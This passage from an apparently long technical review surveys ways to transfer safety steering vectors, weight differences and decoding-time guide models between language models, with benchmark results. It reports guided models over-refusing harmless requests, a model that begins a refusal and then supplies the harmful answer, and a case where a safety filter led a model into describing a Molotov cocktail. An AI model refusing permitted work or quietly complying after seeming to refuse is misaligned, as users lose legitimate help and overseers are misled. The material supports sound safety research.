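Fitting the map on harmless prompts is convenient because developers don't have to collect or label harmful replies from the new model. But harmless prompts may not cover the refusal direction. If those in the toy example had differed only in the first number, they would not have shown how to map the second, which makes up most of the refusal vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the general point that when the map's training text doesn't include a concept, a moved vector works only to the extent that the map happens to match the directions the two models use for that concept.

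Some researchers restrict the map to reduce the risk of a poor fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses an orthogonal Procrustes map, which can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them in one direction more than another. It fits the map on one set of concepts and steers with others. The receiving model still needs its own step size.

Moving a detector requires a different calculation from moving a steering vector. A linear *probe* scores an activation $h$ as $w^\top h$, for instance to flag a harmful request. To use model A's probe on model B, researchers first map B's activation back to A with $M_{B \to A}$ and then score it. This is equivalent to using the probe $M_{B \to A}^\top w$ in B, whereas a steering vector $v$ from A becomes $M_{A \to B}\, v$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that the two rules give the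 same vector when the map is orthogonal. In general they don't, so a direction that still detects a behaviour after the move may not control it well.

### Moving a vector to reduce unsafe tool calls

PRISM, from October 2026, is the most detailed safety test of a learned map. It uses models that can call tools, such as programs that search company records or process job applications. In one scenario, the user asks the model to exclude job candidates who went to public school or live in low-income neighbourhoods. A model can refuse such a request in words and still issue the harmful call, so Bonás and colleagues counted a reply as a violation if it contained a valid call that would advance the request, even alongside a refusal. They recorded the calls without running the tools.

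The researchers built each vector from 35 scenarios in five languages, with four replies per prompt. Let $z_i$ be the share of unsafe replies to prompt $i$ and $\bar z$ the average share for that language. For each language, the vector is

$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)\, A(x_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $A(x_i)$ is the activation just before the model starts its reply. The team added up the five vectors and scaled the total to length 1. This is a graded version of subtracting two averages. If half of the prompts always led to unsafe calls and half never did, the weights would be +0.5 and −0.5, and the result would point in the same direction as an ordinary difference of means. The vector points towards unsafe calls, so the safety intervention subtracts it.

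To translate the vector, the team ran the smaller and the larger model on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts. They reduced each model's activations to 256 *principal components*, the directions in which the activations varied most. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, then predicted the larger model's components from the smaller model's. Multiplying the three steps together gives the map

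$$M = P_R\, B\, P_S^\top,$$

where $P_S^\top$ compresses the source activation, $B$ holds the regression coefficients and $P_R$ expands the result to the larger model's width. A second set of 512 harmless prompts was used only to choose the number of components and the size of the penalty.

The researchers also had to choose the steering strength again. They tried several values on 17 further scenarios and rejected any that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than five points. They measured strength relative to how much each model's activations normally vary along the vector. Both sizes of Llama ended up with the same relative strength, but the 14B Ministral model needed four times as much as the 8B model.

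The final test had 40 scenarios in five languages, with 800 replies per condition. The system prompt described the tools but included no instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Move | Unsafe calls before | Unsafe calls after | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | 7.65 points (1.9 to 12.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | 35.15 points (23.2 to 46.5) |
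| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | 1.0% | Not tested | None available |

The Qwen models made no relevant tool calls in the scenarios for choosing the strength, so there were none to reduce and the procedure selected a strength of zero. We can't tell from this result whether the map would have worked. In the other two pairs, accuracy on 914 legitimate tool-use tasks fell by only 0.77 points in Ministral 14B and stayed the same in Llama 70B.

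A good fit between the activations didn't predict a large effect. The Llama map had the highest prediction error of the three, and its 256 components captured only 42% of the original vector's squared length, but it produced the larger reduction. This may be partly because Llama 70B started with many more unsafe calls and so had more room to improve.

The moved vectors did about as well as native vectors, which were built directly in the larger models. In Llama 70B, the native vector reduced unsafe calls by 29.9 points, about five points less than the moved one. In Ministral 14B, the native vector reduced them by 2.8 points at the strength selected for it and by 10.5 points at the higher strength used for the moved vector. At that higher strength, it also lowered tool accuracy by 3.4 points.

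A map therefore saves developers only the work of collecting enough labelled violations to build a new vector. They still need the larger model's activations on harmless prompts, and they need its replies to harmful requests to set the vector's strength. A map could be valuable for a model that seldom misbehaves, although the Qwen result shows that developers also have little to tune the strength on with such a model.

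The controls leave some doubt about what the vector changes. Random directions moved the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, so the direction matters. But a vector built to predict *any* tool call, harmful or not, reduced unsafe calls by 28.4 points in Llama 70B and 10.3 in Ministral 14B, and a vector built from shuffled labels reduced them by 17.6 points in Llama 70B. Much of the benefit may come from making the model less likely to call any tool in response to a harmful request, rather than from a specific representation of harm. The stable scores on legitimate tasks suggest that this effect doesn't extend to ordinary requests.

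### How much the result depends on the judge

The figures in the table come from one judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. When Bonás and colleagues had two other models judge the Llama 70B replies, the estimated reduction was 38.62 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.38 with Grok 4.5. Those two judges' labels differed on 59% of the 952 replies that contained a candidate call, and there were no human labels to check them against.

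The judges disagree mostly about how many calls were unsafe before steering. Claude rated 53.6% of calls unsafe before steering and 15.0% afterwards, while Grok rated 18.3% and 5.9% unsafe. All three judges found a relative drop of roughly 70%, so the claim that steering removed most of the unsafe calls is much better supported than any figure in percentage points. However, it is based on only 40 scenarios, many of them closely related, and on proposed calls rather than completed actions. Steering was also tested with tools that ran in simulated environments, but only in the smaller models, using those models' own vectors.

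The study's headline figure for Arabic, a reduction of 21.95 points, comes from moving a vector between languages, not between models. The researchers built the vector for Llama 3.1 8B from prompts in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, then used it in the same model on Arabic prompts. The activation space was the same, so no map was needed. They also kept the layer and strength fixed. Unsafe calls fell from 33 of 42 labelled replies to 25 of 43, but the replies came from only 11 scenarios, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 2.6 to 44.1 points.

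That vector also used labels from a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression can provide more examples of misbehavior by making a model misbehave more often, but it had the opposite effect on this Llama model. Labels from the uncompressed model gave a larger estimated reduction in Arabic, 26.2 points, but the interval included zero. Transfer between the other five languages was uneven. In Llama 8B, vectors built in the language of the test reduced unsafe calls by 44 points on average, while vectors from another language reduced them by 20. The gap was wider for Hindi, at 40 points against 5.

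### Other maps and where they failed

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit a map between two models without running either on any prompts. They used the *unembedding* vectors, the stored lists of numbers that a model compares with its last activation to score each token. Models in the same family share a tokenizer, so each of the 100,000 tokens gives a matching pair of vectors. Least squares then gives a matrix that converts one model's vectors into the other's space.

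Moving a steering vector to another model can work because adding a token's unembedding vector to the last activation makes that token more likely. A vector added at an earlier layer can also persist to the last layer, because later layers only add to it. If a refusal vector partly consists of directions that promote words of refusal, a map between the two models' vocabularies can transfer that part to the other model.

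Lee, Weber and colleagues moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion-parameter model. For most of seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, these vectors had similar effects to the larger model's own. However, the test was much easier than handling a real harmful request. The model chose between two written answers, and the researchers measured how the probabilities changed. One refusal question was "Is there a God?", and the model could either say yes or decline to give an opinion. The researchers tested free writing only in GPT-2, an old family of small models, where moved vectors usually reduced toxic text about as much as the model's own.

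The method depends on the two models' vocabularies having a similar layout. The layouts were mostly similar within the GPT-2 family, as were the unembeddings in Llama 3, but the similarity was weak between models in the Gemma 2 family. The method may therefore fail even between models that share a family and a tokenizer.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved steering vectors between Gemma 2 models. The vectors were meant to make the model reply in a particular language without an instruction in the prompt. To move them, they trained one map from the 2B model's activations to the 9B model's and another in the reverse direction, using activations from ordinary web text. The training penalised prediction errors and any difference between an activation and its value after passing through both maps.

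For some languages, the moved vector worked almost as well as the native one. The 2B model's German vector made the 9B model reply in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the native vector. The Greek vector worked only 4% of the time, compared with 87% for the native one. In 12 of 20 languages, the moved vector succeeded in 4% of replies or fewer, although in five of those the native vector hardly worked either. Occasionally the moved vector did much better than the native one, as in French, where it worked 69% of the time compared with 9%. Languages that were common in the web text tended to transfer better, which fits the concern that a map can't transfer a direction its training data barely covers.

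Chen and colleagues got weaker results with vectors for following formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that chat software puts around each message. The vectors came from the last token of the prompt, after several of these special tokens, but the web text used to fit the map contained none. Refusal vectors often come from the same position, so developers who want to move one should probably fit the map on complete chat prompts. Bonás and colleagues included the chat format and their vectors moved better, but they also used different models and behaviours.

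These transfers all stayed within one model family. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) also tested maps between families, feeding one model's translated activations into another model's final scoring step. Some pairs produced coherent text, particularly when their tokenizers split text in similar ways. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters made poor sources, and moving from a stronger model to a weaker one worked better than the reverse. The maps worked only in the last one or two layers and failed almost completely in the early and middle layers.

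That is a concern for steering, which often acts in the middle of a model. Steering vectors may still transfer between families, though, because replacing the whole activation is much harder than adding one useful direction to it. The finding that small models make poor sources is also hard to apply directly. Lee, Weber and colleagues steered an 8B model with vectors from a 1B model, but only within one family and with multiple-choice answers.

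A shared dictionary of features may be a better way to connect many models than a separate map for every pair. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, on four models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models share the dictionary, but each has its own direction for every feature. One model's features could reconstruct about 75% of the variation in another's activations, compared with 80% for its own. A developer could in principle find a feature related to refusal once and look up the matching direction in each model. The researchers also added new models without changing the dictionary, but each needed some training.

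### Adding an old weight difference to a new version

Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B without further training. The two generations have the same architecture, so every weight had a counterpart. The table compares the resulting model with the unmodified base model and Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

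| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Base plus Llama 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Adding the old weight difference to a base model produced a model that followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own version. Much less of the skill in competition mathematics carried over, perhaps because Llama 3.0 Instruct itself scored only 28.8 on that test. A weight difference can pass on what the old fine-tuning taught, but not the developer's later improvements to fine-tuning.

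None of these tests measured safety. Meta's instruction tuning includes safety training, so the transferred weight difference probably contains some tendency to refuse harmful requests. How much of that tendency survives the transfer is unknown, and so is whether the new model refuses in the right cases. Instruction-following could transfer better than refusal, which would make the new model more willing to help with any request, including harmful ones.

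The two Llama base models were probably similar to begin with, since their scores differed by no more than two points on any test. To test transfer between less similar models, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and added the resulting weight difference to the others. Adding the difference from the second-to-last checkpoint raised the final checkpoint's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. But the one from the earliest checkpoint lowered the score to 19.6%, even though the two checkpoints shared an architecture and training data.

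The researchers link successful transfer to *linear mode connectivity*, which means that models along a straight line between two sets of weights also perform well. Transfers among the first three checkpoints helped, as did transfers between the last two, but transfers between the two groups often did harm. The boundary between the groups coincided with a change in the pretraining data. A developer can't assume a transfer will work just because the version number changed only slightly, and would need to test each one.

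Further training can repair a bad transfer. The final checkpoint reached 78.6% when the earliest weight difference was added before fine-tuning, which was better than fine-tuning alone. Adding the difference first also shortened the training. An old weight difference may be safer to use as a starting point for fine-tuning, although this loses the main advantage of moving it, which is avoiding training.

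Rinaldi and colleagues tried to make distant models compatible before the transfer. Their method, TransFusion, uses no training data. It searches for the reordering of units that best lines up the old base model with the new one, then applies the same reordering to the weight difference. Attention layers consist of several separate heads, so TransFusion first pairs the heads by comparing their *singular values*, numbers computed from a matrix that don't change when its rows or columns are reordered. It then reorders the units within each pair. Unlike earlier methods, this avoids mixing units from different heads.

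Rinaldi and colleagues tested TransFusion on two versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The versions had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Copying the weight difference without realignment lowered accuracy on all four image tasks, with the largest drop, 22 points, in recognising house numbers. TransFusion raised accuracy on that task by 3.6 points. On four text classification tasks, the gains were 2.5 to 6.5 points.

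TransFusion prevented the damage but recovered little of the original fine-tuning. The old model had learned to classify satellite images with more than 95% accuracy, while the new one rose only from 49% to 54%. A weight edit for safety that lost as much in the move would offer little protection. Reordering also can't change a model's width, so the method doesn't help with a move from an 8B model to a 70B one. It has not been tried on chat models or on safety.

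*SafeGene* (2026) designs a weight change to be reused across models. It compares a safe model with a copy whose safety the researchers deliberately weakened, and distils the difference into an adapter. It then keeps only the layers whose changes seem useful across tasks. For each new target, developers adjust only one scale factor per layer. The target must have a compatible architecture, and the adapter is meant to restore safety in models that have been fine-tuned for another task. Moving the adapter to such a model is easier than moving it to a new model generation, because the fine-tuned model's weights are still close to the source model's.

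### Which moves are ready to use

| Move | Preparation | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference between Llama 3.0 8B and 3.1 8B | None | General ability |
| Safety vector between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | No map | Safety, without a random control |
| Steering vector from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, or Ministral 3 8B to 14B | Learned map, new layer and strength | Unsafe tool calls |
| Steering vector between Llama 3 sizes | Map from the vocabulary | Choices between two answers |
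| Weight difference between separately trained versions | Reordering of units | Image and text classification |

The best-supported way to move a steering vector is to fit a map between two models in the same family, using prompts that resemble the intended use. Reusing the original steering settings without retuning them is risky, since settings that suit one model can make another incoherent. Transferring a weight difference directly to a close successor takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but developers would have to run their own safety tests before relying on it.

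Nobody in these studies moved a steering vector between model families and measured safety, and nobody translated a projection edit. Translating a projection edit would be harder than translating a steering vector, because the formula $P = I - VV^\top$ uses each direction twice. $V^\top$ detects the direction, as a probe does, and $V$ subtracts it, as steering does. Unless the map between models is orthogonal, these two parts follow different translation rules, so mapping $V$ and rebuilding $P$ may remove the wrong component. Chen and colleagues suggest using their maps to move low-rank weight changes such as LoRA adapters, which have a similar two-part structure, but left this for future work. Until someone tests translating the edit, the practical choice is to repeat the procedure in the new model and compute a new projection.

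## Can one guide model make many models safer?

One small guide model has made several other models, including one more than twenty times its size, refuse direct requests for harm far more often. It helped much less against elaborate jailbreaks, and the guided models also refused more harmless requests. A guide is easiest to reuse on models that share its tokenizer, but newer methods can translate between tokenizers.

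### Adding the difference between two small models

Proxy tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, uses a small fine-tuned model and the same small model before fine-tuning. At each step, both small models and the large target read the same text. The software then adds the difference between the small models' logits to the target's logits:

$$s = s_{\text{target}} + s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}}.$$

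The formula comes from DExperts, an earlier method that combined one model of wanted text with one of unwanted text.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and there are only three possible first tokens in the reply. "Sure" would begin a harmful answer, "I" would begin "I can't help with that", and "The" could begin either a harmful answer or a safe one.

| Token | Target | Tuned | Untuned | Combined |
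|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| I | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On its own, the target model gives "I" a probability of about 23% and "Sure" 63%. With the combined logits, "I" rises to 74% and "Sure" falls to 16%. Fine-tuning didn't change the small model's logit for "The", so the target model's logit for that token also stays the same.

The small tuned model's logits reflect both its pretraining and its fine-tuning. Subtracting the untuned version's logits removes most of the effect of pretraining and leaves roughly the effect of fine-tuning. The output still draws on the target model's knowledge, which is usually better than the small model's.

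Liu and colleagues used the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B to guide the base versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B. The same pair worked for both larger models without retraining. On ToxiGen, which gives a model a list of hateful statements and checks whether it adds another, toxic replies fell from 70.4% to 0.1% in the 13B model and from 67.4% to 0.0% in the 70B model. Meta's chat versions of the 13B and 70B models both scored 0.0%.

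Proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version across five measures, but the results varied widely between them. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the guided model scored 32.0%, about halfway between the base model's 9.6% and the chat model's 51.8%. On open questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it scored 85.1%, above the chat model's 79.6%. This counts as closing more than 100% of the gap, which raises the average.

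ToxiGen was the only safety test among the five, and the 7B chat model scored 0.0% on it by itself. Proxy tuning clearly carried that behaviour over to the larger models. The tests didn't measure whether it would also carry over refusals of harmful requests, or how many harmless requests the larger models would then refuse.

A larger target model doesn't always outperform its guide. When a 7B model specialised in Python guided the two larger base models, the guided models did worse than the 7B model alone in three of four comparisons. General pretraining on a larger scale seems to add little once a small model has had a lot of training in one field.

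Proxy tuning needs the target model's logits, ideally for the whole vocabulary, but not its weights. It also improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, even though only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens were available from that closed model. That test measured knowledge rather than safety.

### Training a guide to score every token

Another approach is to train a guide specifically to score text. An ordinary reward model gives a complete reply a single score, which is little help in choosing the next token of an unfinished reply. One workaround is to score the unfinished reply, but the reward model was not trained on such fragments, so its scores become unreliable. Another is to complete the reply for every candidate token and score the results, which is slow.

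GenARM, by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), trains a reward model that scores each token directly. The model has the same form as an ordinary language model, and the reward for a reply $y$ to a request $x$ is the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The training data consists of chosen and rejected replies, as in DPO, the preference method described earlier. For one pair, the loss is

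$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

GenARM trains its guide with the DPO loss, but without the frozen copy of the original model. A model trained with DPO must generate good replies and also stay close to the original. GenARM's guide only has to score chosen replies above rejected ones, because the target model generates the replies.

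To choose a token, the software multiplies the target's probability by a power of the guide's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{1/\beta}.$$

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this method is close to proxy tuning, except that one trained guide replaces the difference between two models. In the three-token example, suppose the guide gives "I" 80% and the other two tokens 10% each. With β at 1, the probability of "I" rises from 23% to 71%. With β at 2, the guide has less influence, and the probability rises only to 46%. An operator can change β at any time without more training.

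GenARM also proves that this kind of reward model can express any ranking of replies that an ordinary one can. For any reward $r$, define a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Its logarithm differs from $r$ by the same amount for every reply to a given request, so the ranking doesn't change. The proof covers complete replies, and picking one token at a time only approximates the ideal result.

GenARM did about as well as DPO. Both methods trained a LLaMA 7B model on the same human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared their replies to 300 prompts. GenARM won 48.0% of the comparisons, DPO won 45.1%, and the rest were ties. An older method that scores unfinished replies with an ordinary reward model won 24.4% of its comparisons with DPO.

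Xu and colleagues then used a single 7B guide with three sizes of Tulu 2, a family of open chat models based on Llama 2. They used AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, to compare each guided model with a DPO-trained version of the same size. The guided model did better than the DPO version at 7B and nearly as well at 13B. At 70B, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement from DPO. The guide came from the same family as its targets. The test measured how much people would like the replies, with no separate score for refusals.

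A guide trained on one overall preference also can't be adjusted later to favour safety over helpfulness. GenARM allows this by training a separate guide for each goal and weighting their scores. However, the guides may conflict because they are trained separately, and every extra guide has to run alongside the target model. PARM, by Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), uses a single guide that takes the goal weights $\alpha$ as an input. It replaces the term $BA$ that LoRA adds to a weight matrix with $B\,W(\alpha)\,A$, where $W(\alpha)$ is a small matrix that depends on $\alpha$.

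A 7B PARM guide steered the 65B Alpaca model. The replies matched the chosen weights more closely than those steered by GenARM's two guides, scoring 3.46 against 1.81 on the team's measure of that match. In another test, a 1.1B guide steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with humour added as a third goal.

The adjustable weights are also a risk, because the guide's safety depends on the setting the operator chooses. When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud, a model guided with all the weight on harmlessness refused and suggested legal ways to save money, but the same guide produced a list of ways to cheat when all the weight was on helpfulness.

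### Stepping in only when a reply looks unsafe

Proxy tuning and GenARM adjust every token, even in replies that would have been safe anyway, which can make those replies less helpful or change their style for no benefit. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (May 2026), describes a filter that changes the target model's output only when the next token looks dangerous.

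The filter relies on a *value*, $V_t$, the probability that the finished reply will be safe given the request and the text so far. It removes any token that would bring this value below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_c(y_t) = \frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t \ge c\}}{Z_c}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the remaining tokens. In the three-token example, suppose the values after "Sure", "I" and "The" are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 removes "Sure". The target's probabilities for "I" and "The" then rise from 23% and 14% to 62% and 38%. If all three values had been above 0.5, the probabilities would have stayed the same.

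In practice, the software draws one token from the target and keeps it if it passes. If it fails, the software draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

The threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs a safe reply. If $p$ is the chance that the target answers a given prompt safely without help, then

$$P(\text{filter intervenes} \mid \text{reply would be safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

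where the average on the right is over prompts. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 would disturb at most 4.8% of safe replies, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%.

This limit assumes exact values, but in practice a small classifier estimates them. The researchers therefore calibrate the threshold on a set of safe replies from the target. They record the lowest estimated value in each reply and choose a threshold that few of these minimums fall below. The limit on unnecessary interventions then holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier needs a lower threshold, so the filter catches fewer unsafe replies.

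The filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. All three datasets contain many prompts that invite harmful replies. These figures come from permissive settings, which allowed the filter to intervene on 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies respectively. Replacing even one token counts as an intervention, so many of those replies may have changed only slightly, but the filter was hardly selective at these settings. A stricter limit would typically improve safety less.

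The same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labelled the classifier's training data and scored the final replies, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular standards. The filter also sometimes makes a reply worse. In one published example, the unmodified model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. The filtered version started the same way but then described one.

The filter is the least portable of these methods. The classifier reads the target's own activations, so it can't be attached to another model, even one with the same tokenizer. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts, each with 16 or 24 replies from the target, and used another 1,000 examples for calibration. Developers would have to repeat this for each new target. A classifier that read plain text would be easier to move, but it would still need recalibration, because the value depends on how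 the target tends to finish its sentences.

### Guiding a model with a different tokenizer

Proxy tuning and GenARM both need a guide and a target with the same vocabulary. Each model produces its logits as a list, and each position in the list corresponds to a token. If position 500 means "help" in one model and "river" in another, adding the two lists produces nonsense. The lists may also differ in length.

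This means, for example, that a company with a medical model based on Llama can't simply use a small, safe Qwen model as its guide. Specialised models often need a guide because fine-tuning on medical or financial text can weaken their refusals.

ALIGNBEAM, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed at the company Lexsi Labs and published in June 2026, gets around the mismatch by passing text between the models. It trains neither of them, and works as follows:

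1. Both models read the request, each in its own format, and predict the next token.
2. The software takes the guide's 50 likeliest tokens, turns each into text and splits that text with the target's tokenizer.
3. If the text is a single token for the target, the software mixes the two models' probabilities for it. If the text needs several tokens, the software drops it.
4. The three tokens with the highest mixed probabilities become the first tokens of three separate replies.
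5. The software extends each reply by five more tokens, mixing the two models' predictions each time and taking the likeliest token.
6. The target finishes all three replies without the guide.
7. A judge model rates each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the safest.

The mixed score for a target token $d$ that matches a guide token $s$ is

$$f(d) = \alpha\,P_{\text{guide}}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{target}}(d),$$

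and the software rescales the scores to add up to 1. The weight α is normally 0.5.

Suppose the target again gives "Sure" 63%, "I" 23% and "The" 14%. The guide gives "I" 80%, "Unfortunately" 15% and "Sure" 5%. The software drops "Unfortunately" because it is two tokens for the target. The score for "I" is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.52, and the score for "Sure" is 0.34. After rescaling, "I" has 60% and "Sure" has 40%. "The" disappears because it isn't on the guide's list. The guide therefore affects which openings are possible as well as how likely they are.

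When the guide and target came from different model families, about 12% of the guide's tokens had no single-token match in the target's vocabulary. ALIGNBEAM can drop these tokens with little effect because refusals tend to begin with common words, which most tokenizers store as single tokens. Six tokens are usually enough to start a refusal, and the target then tends to continue it.

### How much safer the guided models became

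Chawla and colleagues used one guide, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, with five targets. Three were specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were base models without chat training. Qwen3 8B was the only target that shared the guide's tokenizer. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, the collection of elaborate attacks.

| Target | AdvBench alone | AdvBench guided | WildJailbreak alone | WildJailbreak guided |
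|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| MedLlama 3 8B | 40.2% | 91.7% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3 8B | 29.6% | 94.8% | 42.7% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.2% | 80.6% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 91.9% | 95.8% | 16.1% | 20.9% |
| Average | 38.1% | 91.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

On direct harmful requests, the guide worked in all four pairings with models that used a different tokenizer. The overall average understates its effect because Qwen3 already refused most AdvBench requests without the guide. Excluding Qwen3, the guide raised the average refusal rate from 25% to 90%. The same 3B guide also raised Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate from 16.4% to 87.3%.

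These rates come from phrase matching, which counts gibberish from the base models as compliance. A judge model that looked for actual harm rated an average of 66.5% of AdvBench replies harmless before guidance and 97.2% afterwards. This 31-point improvement is still large, and it is a better estimate of how much harmful help the guide prevented than the 53-point improvement from phrase matching. The 53-point figure is the better estimate of how often the guide produced a recognisable refusal.

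On WildJailbreak, the average gain was only 1.5 points, and the finance model got worse. The developers suggest that this model had used cautious phrases that happened to match the list, and that the guide replaced them with polite refusals that didn't. Their table gives little support for this, because the judge's score for the finance model also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. If the model had only changed its wording, that score should have risen.

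The guided models also refused more harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest. The developers count all these refusals as over-refusal, although XSTest includes some harmful prompts that a model should refuse. The 40.0% figure is also unstable, since a separate run at the same settings gave 24.4%.

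Giving the guide less weight reduced over-refusal somewhat. In that separate run, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 cut XSTest refusals from 24.4% to 16.4%, but AdvBench refusals also fell, from 94.4% to 81.0%. The change made almost no difference on OR-Bench-Hard.

At least one target model needed more guided tokens. With six, DeepSeek-Math often started with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues raised the number to 20, which reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a refusal, so a developer who relied on it could miss the problem.

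The developers also tried a much simpler method on Llama 3.1 8B, which did just as well as ALIGNBEAM. They started every reply with a fixed refusal, "I cannot comply with that request because...", and let the model continue. The model refused 97.7% of AdvBench, compared with 94.4% for ALIGNBEAM, and 23.7% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 22.3%. The judge's scores were also nearly the same. Any opening that sounds like a refusal seems to provide most of the benefit for this model, and a fixed sentence works with every tokenizer.

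A safety prompt, the usual baseline, did not help this model. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 17.5% to 15.6%, which is unsurprising for a base model that was never trained to follow instructions.

Another test replaced the guide with its base version, which had no safety training. AdvBench refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, far above the 17.5% without any guide. The developers attribute the remaining gain to the search over three replies, but the safety-trained Qwen model still chose among those replies. Qwen base models may also have learned to refuse during pretraining, as Qwen3 8B's 91.9% refusal rate suggests. The experiment shows that safety training in the guide helps, but it can't separate the effects of the search, the judge and pretraining.

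ALIGNBEAM can be compared directly with proxy tuning when the tokenizers match. With Qwen2.5 7B as the target and its chat version as the guide, the judge rated 98.2% of replies to HarmBench's standard requests harmless for ALIGNBEAM, 88.6% for proxy tuning and 47.3% for the target alone. Both methods used the same three-reply setting, so the number of replies doesn't explain the difference between them.

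### Why some pairs get worse

All of ALIGNBEAM's main results come from one guide. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examines how much the choice of guide matters. It pairs nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in different combinations and tests the pairs on six benchmarks, two of them about safety.

They used an existing method called Nudging, which uses the guide only when the target's prediction is uncertain. If the target's most likely token has a probability below 40%, the software uses the guide's most likely token instead.

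Some pairs did much better than the target alone, while others did worse. Llama and Gemma guides succeeded about as often with targets from other families as with targets from their own. Qwen guides did worst with other Qwen models, lowering every benchmark score, and had mixed results with other families. A guide therefore may not help even when it shares the target's family and tokenizer.

The same target model could also score very differently with different guides. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% alone, 27% with a small Qwen guide and 59% with a small Gemma guide. These guides had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, so a larger guide might have helped more.

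The researchers first suspected a mismatch in vocabulary. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the target's 50 most likely tokens, and correlated this overlap with the results on each benchmark. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.05, and none was statistically significant. With only nine pairs, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it gave no sign that overlap is a useful way to choose a guide.

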